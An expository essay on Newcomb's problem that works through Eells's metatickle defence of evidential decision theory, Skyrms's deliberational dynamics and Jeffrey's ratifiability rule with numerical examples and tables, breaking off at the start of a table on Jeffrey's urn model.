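# Skyrms's Deliberational Dynamics and the Eells and Jeffrey Defences of Evidential Decision Theory

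## Newcomb's problem and Eells's defence of evidential decision theory

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose when she is unsure what her acts will lead to. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Since the 1970s philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each state of the world given the act, so they favour an act more if it is evidence of a good state of the world. Causal decision theorists judge an act only by what it can bring about.

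In the early 1980s Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same act in the cases thought to divide them, provided the agent knows her own beliefs and desires. Brian Skyrms tested the claim by modelling deliberation as a process in which the agent's probability for her own act changes as she thinks. He found that her deliberation can stall before it reaches the act that causal decision theory recommends. His method, deliberational dynamics, has remained in use after the debate that prompted it. That debate began with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between two boxes or just one of them.

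### The problem and the two rules

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and Robert Nozick presented it to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (A1) or both boxes (A2). A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if he predicted that she would take that box alone. She knows all this. Let M be the proposition that the million is in the opaque box.

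| | M | not M |
|---|---|---|
| A1: only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A2: both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two respectable principles conflict here. One is dominance, which Eells states with a causal condition in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982): if your act does not affect which of two states obtains, and one act leaves you better off in either state, you should do that act. Dominance favours A2, because the predictor has already acted and A2 pays $1,000 more whether or not M is true. The other principle is to perform the act that makes the best outcomes most probable. This seems to favour A1, because people who take one box mostly find a million in it, while people who take both mostly find that box empty.

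The two kinds of expected value make the conflict exact. Their labels come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts, used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals. For an act A in this problem:

V(A) = P(M | A) × (value of A with M) + P(not M | A) × (value of A without M)

U(A) = P(M) × (value of A with M) + P(not M) × (value of A without M)

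The only difference is that V uses the probability of M given the act, while U uses the plain probability of M. The plain probability is right for U because nothing the agent does now can influence M.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the example with a probability of M of 9/10 given A1 and 1/10 given A2, and treats dollars as units of value. Then:

V(A1) = 9/10 × 1,000,000 + 1/10 × 0 = 900,000

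V(A2) = 1/10 × 1,001,000 + 9/10 × 1,000 = 101,000

Evidential decision theory therefore favours taking one box by a wide margin. If m is the agent's unconditional probability of M, then U(A1) is 1,000,000m and U(A2) is 1,000,000m + 1,000, so causal decision theory favours taking both boxes by exactly 1,000, whatever the value of m.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact values 9/10 and 1/10 either. Let D, the evidential gap, be the probability of M given A1 minus its probability given A2. Then V(A1) − V(A2) = 1,000,000D − 1,000. In the example, D is 0.8 and the difference is 799,000. One-boxing has the higher value whenever D is above 0.001, so the two theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. An evidentialist who wants to recommend both boxes therefore has to show that D is below 0.001.

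Some evidentialists defend one-boxing, but others want their theory to recommend taking both boxes because of more realistic versions of the problem. In the medical versions, a physical condition causes both an illness and a tendency to some pleasant, harmless habit. Giving up the habit would be good news about one's health but would not improve it. Eells observes that almost everyone agrees that the right act in such cases is the counterpart of taking both boxes. Lewis, in *Causal decision theory*, concluded that the evidential rule recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

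Eells believed that taking both boxes is correct, but he denied that this was a reason to abandon the evidential rule. He argued that the rule, properly applied, gives the same prescriptions as dominance and causal decision theory, both in the alleged counterexamples and in general. If he was right, evidential theory could do without causal notions altogether, which would be a clear advantage. Jeffrey, who had set it out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), took the same approach.

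### Tickles and screening off

The defence rests on a fact about evidence. Suppose that the agent feels a tickle in her left little finger whenever the predictor has put the million in the box, and never otherwise. The example is Huttegger's. Before she attends to her finger, her choice is evidence about M. Once she has felt the tickle she knows that the million is there, and reaching for one box or for two teaches her nothing further. In general, a fact T screens off an act A from a state S if, once T is known, the act gives no further evidence about the state:

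P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

After the tickle, the probability of M is 1 on either act, so the evidential rule gives V(A1) = 1,000,000 and V(A2) = 1,001,000. If the finger is still, the values are 0 and 1,000. Either way, without using the notion of cause, the evidential theorist prefers taking both boxes by 1,000, the same margin that the causal theorist finds.

Real agents rarely get such sensations, so a defence that depended on them would cover few cases. Eells proposed that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, the metatickle, which is her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires.

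### The common-cause argument

Eells published the argument in 1981 and developed it in the book of the following year. It has four premises.

The first premise is that the act and the prediction have a common cause. Something in the agent's cast of mind or way of making decisions both inclines her to one act and enables the predictor to foresee it. Second, Eells assumes that in a rational agent this cause produces the act only by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which that act is best. The third premise is that she believes this account of herself, and the fourth is that she knows what her beliefs and desires are.

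Let T now be the full description of those beliefs and desires. The agent's act can bear on M only by way of the common cause: taking one box suggests that she is the sort of person for whom the predictor leaves a million. But the common cause reaches her act only through the attitudes that T describes, and she knows T already. Seeing which act the attitudes lead to would tell her nothing more about what produced them. T therefore screens off act from state:

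P(M | A1 and T) = P(M | A2 and T) = P(M | T)

When T is known, the evidential gap is zero, so the conditional probabilities in V equal the plain probability in U and the two formulas give the same numbers.

The metatickle can leave the agent confident that the million is there. Suppose that her attitudes are typical of one-boxers and that P(M | T) is 9/10. Then V(A1) is still 900,000, but V(A2) rises from 101,000 to 901,000, because taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the million is missing. If her attitudes are typical of two-boxers and P(M | T) is 1/10, V(A1) is 100,000 and V(A2) is 101,000, so taking both boxes is better by 1,000 in either case.

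The first premise assumes that the common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, meaning that the effects are independent of each other given the cause. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, later defended evidential decision theory without this assumption. They wanted the defence to depend on the nature of rational deliberation rather than on the nature of causality.

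The argument also needs an assumption about slips, because its premises concern what the agent chooses, while V concerns what she does. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, shows that screening off carries over from choices to acts only if the agent thinks her slips are suitably unconnected with the state. Suppose a predictor foresees slips as well as decisions. Taking one box by accident would then be good evidence of M, even given full knowledge of her beliefs and desires. Eells and Sober answer that standards of rational decision don't apply to an agent who expects her act to match the prediction however she deliberates. That seems right for this extreme case, but Armendt replies that slips can be correlated with the state and still leave the agent a great deal of control, and then she surely has a decision to make.

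In the basic form of the defence, it is also unclear whether the metatickle consists of the beliefs and desires the agent starts with or those she arrives at. Suppose that her attitudes at noon favour taking one box. Once she notices this, screening off takes effect and taking both boxes looks better, but her attitudes are then no longer those of noon. Huttegger calls this "somewhat cavalier treatment of deliberation" the most glaring gap in the defence. Jeffrey's version specified the attitudes at the end of deliberation. Paul Horwich raised the related doubt that an agent may know that her choice results from her beliefs and desires without knowing by what mechanism, so that she could still learn something from the choice. Eells responded in 1984 with a theory of how deliberation unfolds.

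### Lewis and the partly rational agent

Lewis accepts that the defence shows that "a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent", if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thinks that decision theory should also apply to partly rational agents, and that we can still ask what it would be rational for them to do. Such an agent may be moved by things other than her beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell exactly how strong those are before she acts. For her, act and state remain correlated, so the evidential rule still favours taking only one box.

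Huttegger replies first that causal decision theory also idealises its agents. It requires them to identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship, which a less than ideal agent may fail to do. His second reply is that, to find out which theory is the better guide, we should compare the best version of each, used by an agent who can carry it out, regardless of how many people can. He adds, following Robert Stalnaker, that access to one's own beliefs need not be conscious or articulate, because if beliefs can be unconscious, beliefs about beliefs can be too.

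The second reply works if the question is whether a sophisticated evidentialist and a sophisticated causalist would agree, because Lewis's muddled agent is then irrelevant. It does less to defend a theory meant to advise people, which Eells also wanted. In a 1985 remark that Sobel quotes, he called it desirable for a decision theory to apply to less sophisticated agents. In Newcomb's problem, the causal rule gives the same answer at any value of m, so an agent with only the haziest idea of her own opinions can follow it, but the evidential rule gives the answer that Eells thinks correct only if her introspection is nearly complete.

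### Sobel's popcorn problem

Sobel's objection in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) applies even to agents who know themselves perfectly. Sobel grants for the sake of argument that deliberation always removes any non-causal correlation between act and state. He then describes a case in which removing the correlation does not help.

A filmgoer badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too fast to notice consciously, if and only if there is popcorn left. Being suggestible, she expects to go to the lobby if and only if the signal moves her. So she thinks it unlikely that she will go, and much less likely that she will go and find none, which makes going an almost certain sign of popcorn. Sobel ranks the outcomes in words, and the numbers in the table are only illustrative.

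| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | very good (10) | very bad (−10) |
| Stay | bad (−5) | so-so (0) |

Unlike in Newcomb's problem, neither act is better in both states. Suppose her probability of popcorn is 0.01. Then U is −9.8 for going and about 0 for staying, and the sensible thing is to stay. Suppose also that the probability of popcorn is 0.99 given that she goes and 0.001 given that she stays. Then V is 9.8 for going and about 0 for staying.

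She now deliberates as Eells recommends, noting her inclinations and recalculating. The first calculation favours going, so she becomes surer that she will go, and therefore surer that there is popcorn. The next calculation favours going again. Suppose that by the end the correlation has disappeared, as Eells says it should, and her probability of popcorn is near 1 conditional on either act. If both conditional probabilities are 0.99, V is 9.8 for going and −4.95 for staying. She goes to the lobby, although the evidence she had when she sat down indicated that there was no popcorn to buy.

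V and U do agree at that point, since U calculated from her new probabilities also favours going. But a causal deliberator with the same initial beliefs would never have reached that point. She would have leaned towards staying from the start, and that leaning would have confirmed that the popcorn was gone. Sobel anticipates the objection that a subliminal signal is not the kind of cause that works through beliefs and desires. He replies that the same probabilities could rest on a manager who reliably predicts his customers and stocks popcorn to match.

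In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes comes out 1,000 ahead whatever the shared probability of M turns out to be. Eells's argument relies on that feature, and Sobel suspects that Eells would have given up on tickles much earlier if he had not concentrated on problems of this kind. The popcorn problem defeats the broader claim that the evidential rule agrees with causal decision theory in general, though it does not defeat the defence for Newcomb's problem itself.

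### Does causal decision theory need a metatickle too?

Eells countered that causal decision theory goes wrong unless it too attends to metatickles. Armendt discusses a simplified example by Eells and Harper. An agent has three options, A, B and C, and a reliable predictor has forecast only whether she will choose C.

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

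Let f be her probability that the forecast was C. Then U is 1 + 4f for A, 3 − f for B and 2 + 2f for C. The causal rule picks B if f is below 1/3, C if f is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if f is above 1/2. Yet an agent who settles on A has strong evidence that the forecast was "not C", in which case B would have paid her 3 instead of 1. If she settles on C, the forecast was probably C and A would have been better. Only B still looks best when she supposes that she has chosen it. Eells and Harper think B is correct and fault causal decision theory for sometimes recommending A or C. To fix this, Eells has the agent take account of her own inclinations as she deliberates.

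Armendt disagrees, and says that an agent whose beliefs favour A when she has to choose should choose A. If she learns something from watching herself deliberate, she should put it into the causal rule like any other information. The rule is not defective just because she would have chosen differently had she learned more. This seems the better view of the example, which gives a causal decision theorist a reason to care about self-observation when the best act depends on the state and her choice is evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem, she can ignore her own inclinations and still take both boxes, whereas Eells's agent needs to know hers before the evidential rule permits the same choice.

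## Skyrms's model of deliberation and Eells's reply

The metatickle defence describes the end of deliberation, when the agent knows her own beliefs and desires and her act is no longer evidence about the million. Skyrms asked whether an agent who follows the evidential rule from the start would ever reach that point. He answered in a 1982 paper, "Causal Decision Theory", and returned to the question in the book *Pragmatics and Empiricism* (1984). His argument needs two assumptions, one about how the agent's inclinations change as she deliberates and one about how the evidential gap closes.

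### How deliberation feeds back on itself

While the agent deliberates, she is unsure what she will end up doing. Let p, her choice probability, be her current probability that she will end by taking both boxes. Since her act is evidence about the prediction, p bears on whether the million is there:

P(M) = (1 − p) × P(M | A1) + p × P(M | A2)

With the values used earlier, 9/10 and 1/10, this comes to 0.9 − 0.8p. An agent who is evenly undecided gives M a probability of 0.5. If she then leans towards taking one box and p drops to 0.1, the probability of M rises to 0.82, although she has received no news from outside.

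Her choice probabilities give her evidence about the states, and this evidence may change the expected values of the acts. She expects to act on her decision theory, so she becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act now looks better. That changes her choice probabilities, and the process repeats. A state of mind that another round of deliberation would leave unchanged is a deliberational equilibrium. It is stable if deliberation brings her back to it after a small disturbance.

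The agent could stop after the first calculation and do whatever looks best. According to Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, Skyrms argues that stopping would be incoherent for an agent who thinks that further rounds might lead her to a different decision. The argument leaves out the time and effort that thinking takes, which would give a real agent a reason to stop early.

Skyrms's law of motion fixes the direction in which she moves. For an agent who uses the evidential rule:

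- p rises while V(A2) is greater than V(A1);
- p falls while V(A2) is less than V(A1);
- p stays where it is when the two are equal.

A causal deliberator follows the same law with U in place of V. Huttegger notes that the law is reasonable if the agent treats an act's current value as her best estimate of the value it will have when she finishes deliberating.

The law leaves the speed open. One rule that settles it is the "Darwin" rule, which Skyrms adapted from evolutionary game theory. An act gains probability in proportion to how well it does against the average:

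new p = p × (value of A2) / (average value of the two acts, weighted by their choice probabilities)

The following example, which is not one of Skyrms's own, uses the familiar numbers to show how the two theories differ. Both deliberators start at p = 0.5, so P(M) is also 0.5. For the causal deliberator, U(A1) is 500,000 and U(A2) is 501,000, with an average of 500,500. Her new p is 0.5 × 501,000 / 500,500, or about 0.5005. For the evidential deliberator, V(A1) is 900,000 and V(A2) is 101,000. The average is again 500,500, but her new p is 0.5 × 101,000 / 500,500, or about 0.101.

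If the conditional probabilities stay fixed, the evidential deliberator needs only three rounds to become more than 99 per cent sure that she will take one box. The causal deliberator needs roughly a thousand rounds to become 99 per cent sure that she will take both, because the $1,000 advantage is small compared with the half a million dollars or so she expects either way. As she deliberates, her probability that the opaque box contains the million, P(M), also falls towards 0.1. This does not affect her choice, because U(A2) exceeds U(A1) by 1,000 at every value of P(M).

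### Where evidential deliberation stalls

Suppose first that the agent learns from deliberation only how likely she is to perform each act. Her beliefs then change by probability kinematics, also called Jeffrey conditioning, which leaves P(M | A1) and P(M | A2) fixed. The evidential gap D stays at 0.8, V(A1) stays 799,000 ahead of V(A2), and p falls towards zero unless she starts out certain that she will take both boxes. An evidentialist who deliberates this way therefore becomes surer that she will take only one box, which causal decision theory forbids.

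Eells could fairly object that this version leaves out the metatickle. His agent learns about her beliefs and desires as well as her acts, and this should make the two conditional probabilities converge. So in the second stage of his argument, Skyrms let D vary continuously with p and shrink to zero as p nears 0 or 1. An agent who is almost certain what she will do has already learned almost everything she could learn from doing it. Skyrms took this assumption from his opponents, who both thought that deliberation ends with the agent nearly certain of her act.

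V(A1) − V(A2) is still 1,000,000D − 1,000, so the acts tie when D is 0.001, and below that the evidential rule favours taking both boxes. To see where the ties fall, take D = 3.2p(1 − p), again only as an illustration. This gives the familiar gap of 0.8 when the agent is evenly undecided and no gap at either extreme.

| p | D | V(A1) − V(A2) | Direction of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00032 | about −680 | rises |
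| about 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0 | stays |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | about 2,200 | falls |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 799,000 | falls |
| 0.999 | 0.0032 | about 2,200 | falls |
| about 0.9997 | 0.001 | 0 | stays |
| 0.9999 | 0.00032 | about −680 | rises |

An agent who begins at p = 0.5 drifts towards taking one box. As she becomes surer of this choice, her act provides less evidence, and near p = 0.0003 that evidence is worth only $1,000, which is what she would gain by taking the second box as well. This equilibrium is stable, because if she leans further towards one box, taking both looks better. If she leans away, her act becomes more informative and taking one box looks better again.

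The tie near 0.9997 is unstable. If the agent's probability of taking both boxes is just below it, that probability falls to 0.0003, and if it is just above, she becomes certain that she will take both. She can therefore reach the act that Eells recommends only if she was already more than 99.97 per cent sure of it when she started.

The ties exist for any continuous D that is above 0.001 somewhere in the middle and falls to zero at both ends, because it has to pass through 0.001 on each side. Their positions depend on the function and on the amounts of money in the boxes. If the transparent box held $500,000, the acts would tie at D = 0.5, and with the same function the stable equilibrium would lie near p = 0.19. An agent stuck there would be in real doubt about what to do, whereas with the standard amounts she is almost decided.

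In Skyrms's words, she is almost sure that one box is right but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". This is enough to defeat the reconciliation, because the two acts have equal value at the equilibrium, so the evidential rule seems to permit either, while causal decision theory does not permit taking one box (A1). The conflict looks worse if she has to act at once. Pacuit's *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, an account of Skyrms's later theory, treats the choice probabilities at any stage as those with which the agent would act if she stopped deliberating. On that reading, she would take one box about 9,997 times in 10,000.

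According to the defence, V and U would agree once the agent had taken the metatickle into account, which requires D to be zero. In Skyrms's model, D is zero only when p is exactly 0 or 1. The evidential rule moves p away from 0, and from almost every starting point it also keeps p from reaching 1.

### Eells's reply

Eells replied in "Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation" (1984). He kept the assumption that D vanishes as the agent becomes certain of her act, but dropped the law of motion. His agent also has an attitude to how urgent it is to act, and depending on how soon she wants a decision, she avoids states of indecision late in deliberation. Eells argued that such an agent ends up taking both boxes. He thought p would naturally be very close to 1 or 0 at the moment of choice.

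But 0.0003 is also very close to 0. At Skyrms's equilibrium, a tiny remaining correlation, multiplied by a million dollars, still balances the sure thousand. It is also unclear, as Huttegger remarks, whether urgency alone would lead an agent stuck there to take both boxes rather than one. She is closer to being certain of taking one box. To become certain of taking both, she would have to cross the whole middle range, where one box looks better by up to $799,000.

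Huttegger's main objection is that Eells's reply, even if it worked, would not defend evidential decision theory as it stood. An agent's preferences among the acts do not express whether she dawdles or rushes. If this helps to determine her choice, Huttegger argues, then Eells has devised a new decision theory that contains parts of the evidential one, and has not reconciled evidential and causal decision theory.

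Eells might correctly answer that the law of motion is an addition too, but the law uses only the values that evidential theory already assigns to the acts. He could try to bring urgency inside the theory by counting delay as a disadvantage. But delay is equally bad whichever act she finally chooses, so it would give her a reason to stop deliberating but no reason to settle on two boxes. The objection therefore seems sound. Huttegger's own later repair keeps the law of motion and changes the assumption about D.

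However, the broader claim that V and U always agree in the end is false on any model of deliberation. Skyrms (1990) proved this in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* with the example of a nice demon. The demon predicts whether the agent will go left or right and arranges a reward if her choice matches the prediction, worth 1 for left and 2 for right. She is certain that the prediction is correct and 90 per cent sure that she will go left. V is then 1 for left and 2 for right.

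These values cannot change while she deliberates. She began by giving a mistaken prediction a probability of zero. If she later raised that probability, a bettor could first get a bet from her for free that pays $1 if the prediction is mistaken, then sell it back to her at a positive price after the change. She would lose money whatever happened, so coherence requires her to keep the probability at zero. If she ends up certain that she will go left, she is also certain that the demon predicted left, so U is 1 for left and 0 for right, while V still ranks right above left.

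Skyrms concluded that no coherent model in which the probabilities of states given acts change continuously can make V and U coincide in the limit for every set of starting beliefs. He granted that this might not be decisive, because a defender could say that a suitably rational agent would never have the starting beliefs for which V and U fail to coincide. The theorem counts against the general claim, as Sobel's popcorn problem does, but it does not affect Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, since no probability there need be zero.

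### The general theory of 1990

Skyrms (1990) published *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* eight years after the Newcomb argument. The book generalized the method and applied it mainly to games. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, traces Skyrms's whole investigation back to the contrast between evidential and causal deliberation in the 1982 paper.

It allows for any number of acts. The agent's state of indecision is a list of probabilities, one for each act, and the average value of the acts weighted by these probabilities is the status quo. A rule for revising the list "seeks the good" if it meets two conditions:

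- it raises the probability of an act only if that act is better than the status quo;
- it raises the total probability of all the acts that are better than the status quo, if there are any.

When there are only two acts and the agent is certain of neither, an act has a higher expected utility than the average exactly when it has a higher expected utility than the other act, so the two conditions amount to the law of motion.

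Such rules can differ enormously in pace. Besides the Darwin rule, the book uses a "Nash" rule, based on a construction of the mathematician John Nash. It gives each act a covetability, which is the amount by which the act exceeds the status quo, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The new probability of an act is:

(k × old probability + covetability) / (k + sum of all covetabilities)

Here k is an index of caution, and a higher k means slower movement. For the causal deliberator at p = 0.5, the covetability of taking both boxes is 500. With k = 1, the Nash rule moves her to p = 0.999 in one round, while the Darwin rule moves her only to 0.5005.

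Yet Skyrms showed that if the feedback from choice probabilities to beliefs about the states is continuous, at least one equilibrium exists, and all rules that seek the good share the same equilibria. At equilibrium, the agent's state of indecision is a mixture of acts with the highest expected utility available. The Darwin rule needs a small qualification, because it multiplies old probabilities and so can never raise an act's probability from zero. This doesn't affect the stalled evidentialist, because when V(A1) equals V(A2), neither act is better than the average, and no rule that seeks the good as measured by V will change her probabilities.

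In a game, the states that matter to each player are the other players' choices. Skyrms assumed that the players' starting probabilities and their rules are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Each player can then work through the others' calculations and update her beliefs about what they will do. Under these conditions, all the players are at a deliberational equilibrium if and only if their states of indecision form a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's act, or mixture of acts, is a best reply to those of the others. Game theorists had long treated Nash equilibrium as the mark of rational play, and Skyrms derived it from each player's attempt to do the best she can.

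Harper works through a game in which one player tries to frighten another. Row can comply or defy, and Column can be aggressive or back down. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Aggressive | Back down |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Defy | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

The game has one equilibrium in which Row complies because Column threatens to be aggressive, and another in which Row defies and Column backs down. The threat is not credible, since carrying it out against a defiant Row would lower Column's payoff by 0.5. If both players start at even odds and follow the Darwin rule, then after one round Column's probability of backing down is 0.6 and Row's probability of defying is still 0.5. These probabilities rise to about 0.78 and 0.62 after three rounds, and to about 0.98 and 0.90 after six. Deliberation thus leads the players towards the sensible equilibrium, which the definition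 of Nash equilibrium alone does not single out.

Whether deliberation settles on a Nash equilibrium depends on who interacts with whom. *Local interactions and the dynamics of rational deliberation* extends the model to local interaction and shows that deliberation can then settle on outcomes that match none of the game's Nash equilibria.

Harper raises a different worry, about starting points. In his second example, the first player can take a safe 0.6 or go left or right. If she declines the safe option, the second player guesses which way she went, and does better by guessing correctly. Going left gives the first player 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong, while going right gives her 0.2 if it is correct and 0.8 if it is wrong. From equal starting probabilities, the Darwin rule raises the probability of the safe option from 1/3 to 0.375 and lowers the other two equally. The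 second player therefore never gets a reason to favour either guess, and the first player settles on the safe 0.6.

Harper thinks rational players would reason their way to a better outcome. Going right makes no sense for a player who expects her opponent to anticipate it, because 0.2 is less than 0.6. So an opponent who has to guess should guess left, and the first player can get 1. Harper concludes that the theory needs some account of which starting probabilities are reasonable. In Skyrms's Newcomb model, too, the starting probability alone determines whether an evidential deliberator ends up taking both boxes or stalls.

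## Jeffrey's ratifiability and his later doubts about Newcomb's problem

Like Eells, Jeffrey wanted to show that an evidentialist can take both boxes, but he changed his mind several times about how. He first defended evidential decision theory as it stood, then revised it, and finally denied that Newcomb's problem is a decision problem.

### Choosing for the person you will be

In "The Logic of Decision Defended" (1981), Jeffrey held that the agent acts on the beliefs she has at the end of deliberation, not those she starts with. The probabilities of 9/10 and 1/10 apply before she has made up her mind. Once she has decided, she has already learned from her decision whatever her disposition could reveal about the prediction, so taking the boxes gives her no further evidence about it.

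The second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) turned this idea into a rule that the agent can apply in advance. For each act, she supposes that she has finally decided on it and calculates V for every act on that supposition. The supposed act is ratifiable if its V is at least as high as that of every other act, and Jeffrey advised choosing a ratifiable act. His maxim, which Sobel quotes, was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

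In Newcomb's problem, supposing a decision, like the metatickle, makes the probability of M the same for both acts. Taking both boxes is then worth 1,000 more than taking one, whichever decision the agent supposes, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

Unlike Eells's defence, the rule doesn't require the agent to know her own beliefs and desires, only to be able to suppose that she has decided. Sobel suggests that this was part of its appeal, because less sophisticated agents could use it. But the rule changes the theory by adding decisions as something distinct from acts and prior to them, and the agent no longer simply maximizes V. James M. Joyce, in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, describes a two-stage procedure in which the agent discards the acts that are not ratifiable and then maximizes expected utility among the rest.

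### The prisoner's dilemma and van Fraassen's variant

Jeffrey tested the rule on the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners, whom he later called Alma and Boris, must each confess or stay silent, and neither can influence the other. The table gives Alma's years in prison as negative numbers.

| | Boris confesses | Boris stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Alma confesses | −4 | 0 |
| Alma stays silent | −10 | −1 |

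Confessing is better for Alma whatever Boris does. But she thinks they are so alike that he will almost certainly do what she does. V is therefore about −4 for confessing and −1 for staying silent, so she should stay silent under the unrevised evidential rule. Jeffrey thought this was bad advice.

He then assumed that, once Alma supposes she has made a particular decision, what she actually does gives her no further evidence about Boris. If she has decided to confess, Boris has almost certainly decided the same, even if she slips and stays silent. Confessing is then worth −4 and staying silent −10. If she has decided to stay silent, confessing is worth 0 and staying silent −1. Confessing is better in both cases, so only confessing is ratifiable.

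Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which the slips between decision and act are also correlated. If something stopped Alma from confessing after she had decided to, it would probably stop Boris too. Her performance then remains evidence about his, even when she supposes that she has made a particular decision.

| Case | Decision supposed | V(confess) | V(stay silent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's | confess | −4 | −10 |
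| Jeffrey's | stay silent | 0 | −1 |
| van Fraassen's | confess | −4 | −1 |
| van Fraassen's | stay silent | −4 | −1 |

In the variant only silence is ratifiable, although Jeffrey was still sure that Alma should confess. He conceded in the 1983 edition that the rule doesn't always work, writing that it gives the right solution in many "(alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases. Sobel thinks Jeffrey added the aside just before the book went to press.

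Sobel doubts that the variant is realistic. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, because the decision is assumed to be final. The remaining slips are accidents such as a stroke or a secret dose of a truth drug, and Alma has little reason to think that one would affect her if and only if it affected Boris. But the case only has to be possible to refute the rule. Sobel also argues that the rule goes wrong in his popcorn problem on quite natural assumptions, since going to the lobby is ratifiable there and staying put is not.

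Jeffrey's ratifiability rule fails because of the gap Armendt found in Eells's argument. Supposing that the agent has made a particular decision screens off the act from the state only if slips between decision and act are independent of the state.

### Skyrms's definition and what it requires

Skyrms gave ratifiability a precise definition that avoids the difficulty about slips. Let U(B given A) be the causal expected utility that act B would have if the agent learned that she was going to do A. It is the average value of B's outcomes, weighted by the probability of each state given A. Then:

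A is ratifiable if U(A given A) ≥ U(B given A) for every alternative B.

U(A given A) equals V(A), so the definition compares an act's own evidential value with the causal utility of its rivals. In van Fraassen's variant, U(confess given confess) is about −4, while U(stay silent given confess) is about −10 because it combines Alma's silence with the near certainty that Boris confesses. Confessing is therefore ratifiable again. Silence is not, because U(confess given stay silent) is about 0, which is higher than U(stay silent given stay silent), at about −1.

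This repair did not suit Jeffrey's aims, however, because the agent must identify states outside her influence to calculate U, and he wanted decision theory to do without that kind of causal judgement. As Skyrms pointed out, someone who has identified those states can find the right act more simply by maximizing U.

Skyrms proved that pursuing a ratifiable act is safe in one sense. Suppose that the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously during deliberation, that the agent ends up certain of doing A, and that A is ratifiable throughout some final period before she acts. Then A maximizes U at the moment of choice. If it did not, some rival B would have a higher U at that moment. She is certain of A by then, so supposing that she will do A changes nothing, and U(B given A) would exceed U(A given A). By continuity, it would also have done so slightly earlier, which contradicts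 the assumption that A was ratifiable then.

An act that is ratifiable at the start of deliberation may stop being ratifiable along the way, so initial ratifiability isn't enough. The theorem also requires deliberation to end in certainty. Skyrms noted that if the probability of the chosen act falls short of 1, the misleading correlation in Newcomb's problem can easily persist. This happens in his own model to the evidentialist whose deliberation stalls before reaching certainty, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

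Suppose that an agent expects to learn something before she acts, perhaps only by thinking, and knows that she will then choose the act with the highest U. Skyrms proved that if she also knows which act each possible finding would lead her to choose, she must already be sure that she will choose an act that is ratifiable now. For her, supposing that she will do an act amounts to supposing that one of the findings that would lead to it is true. Since the act is best given each of those findings, it is also best given that one of them is true.

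Only two-boxing (A2) is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, so before she begins to deliberate, this agent must be certain that she will take both boxes. V(A1) depends on the probability of M given an act she is certain not to perform, so it is undefined and V cannot conflict with U. This is a curious vindication of Jeffrey's reasoning, because it applies to an agent who knows that she maximizes U and so gives no reason to think that an agent who maximizes V would take both boxes. The self-knowledge it requires is also stronger than it looks, since nobody can have it in a problem with no ratifiable act.

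Ratifiability has fared better in game theory. Skyrms found that Robert Aumann's 1987 argument about players who all know that they are rational used the idea without naming it. If each player is sure that she will do a ratifiable act, none would want to deviate after being told privately which act she was going to do. If the players also share the same probabilities, they are in a correlated equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium if they already know what they will do. Joyce adds that many causal decision theorists took up ratifiability after Jeffrey had abandoned it as a solution to Newcomb's problem.

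### Jeffrey's urn

Jeffrey tried again in 1988, in "How to Probabilize a Newcomb Problem", by describing how the agent's beliefs change as she deliberates. In a later chapter, *Decision*, he sets out the model with an urn of tickets marked "1" and "2". The agent's choice is a random draw from the urn, and the prediction is an independent draw from the same urn. The mix of tickets represents whatever disposition lies behind both the choice and the prediction.

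Let x be the unknown proportion of tickets marked "2". At first the agent regards every value of x as equally likely. As she deliberates, her opinion shifts towards one end of the range or the other. If it shifts towards two boxes, her probability density for x at time t is (t + 1)xᵗ, which is flat at t = 0 and concentrates near x = 1 as t grows. Averaging over x gives:

P(A2) = ∫₀¹ x(t + 1)xᵗ dx = (t + 1)/(t + 2)

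P(A2 and a prediction of A2) = ∫₀¹ x²(t + 1)xᵗ dx = (t + 1)/(t + 3)

Dividing the second by the first, the probability that the predictor foresaw A2, given A2, is (t + 2)/(t + 3). So P(M | A2) = 1/(t + 3). The corresponding integrals with 1 − x in place of the factors x and x² give P(A1) = 1/(t + 2) and P(M | A1) = 2/(t + 3). The evidential gap is therefore

D = 2/(t + 3) − 1/(t + 3) = 1/(t + 3)

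If her opinion shifts towards one box instead, the density is the mirror image, (t + 1)(1 − x)ᵗ. P(A2) is then 1/(t + 2), and D is again 1/(t + 3). The two acts tie when D is 0.001, at t = 997.

| | P(A2) | P(M given A1) | P(M given A2) | V(A1) | V(A2) |
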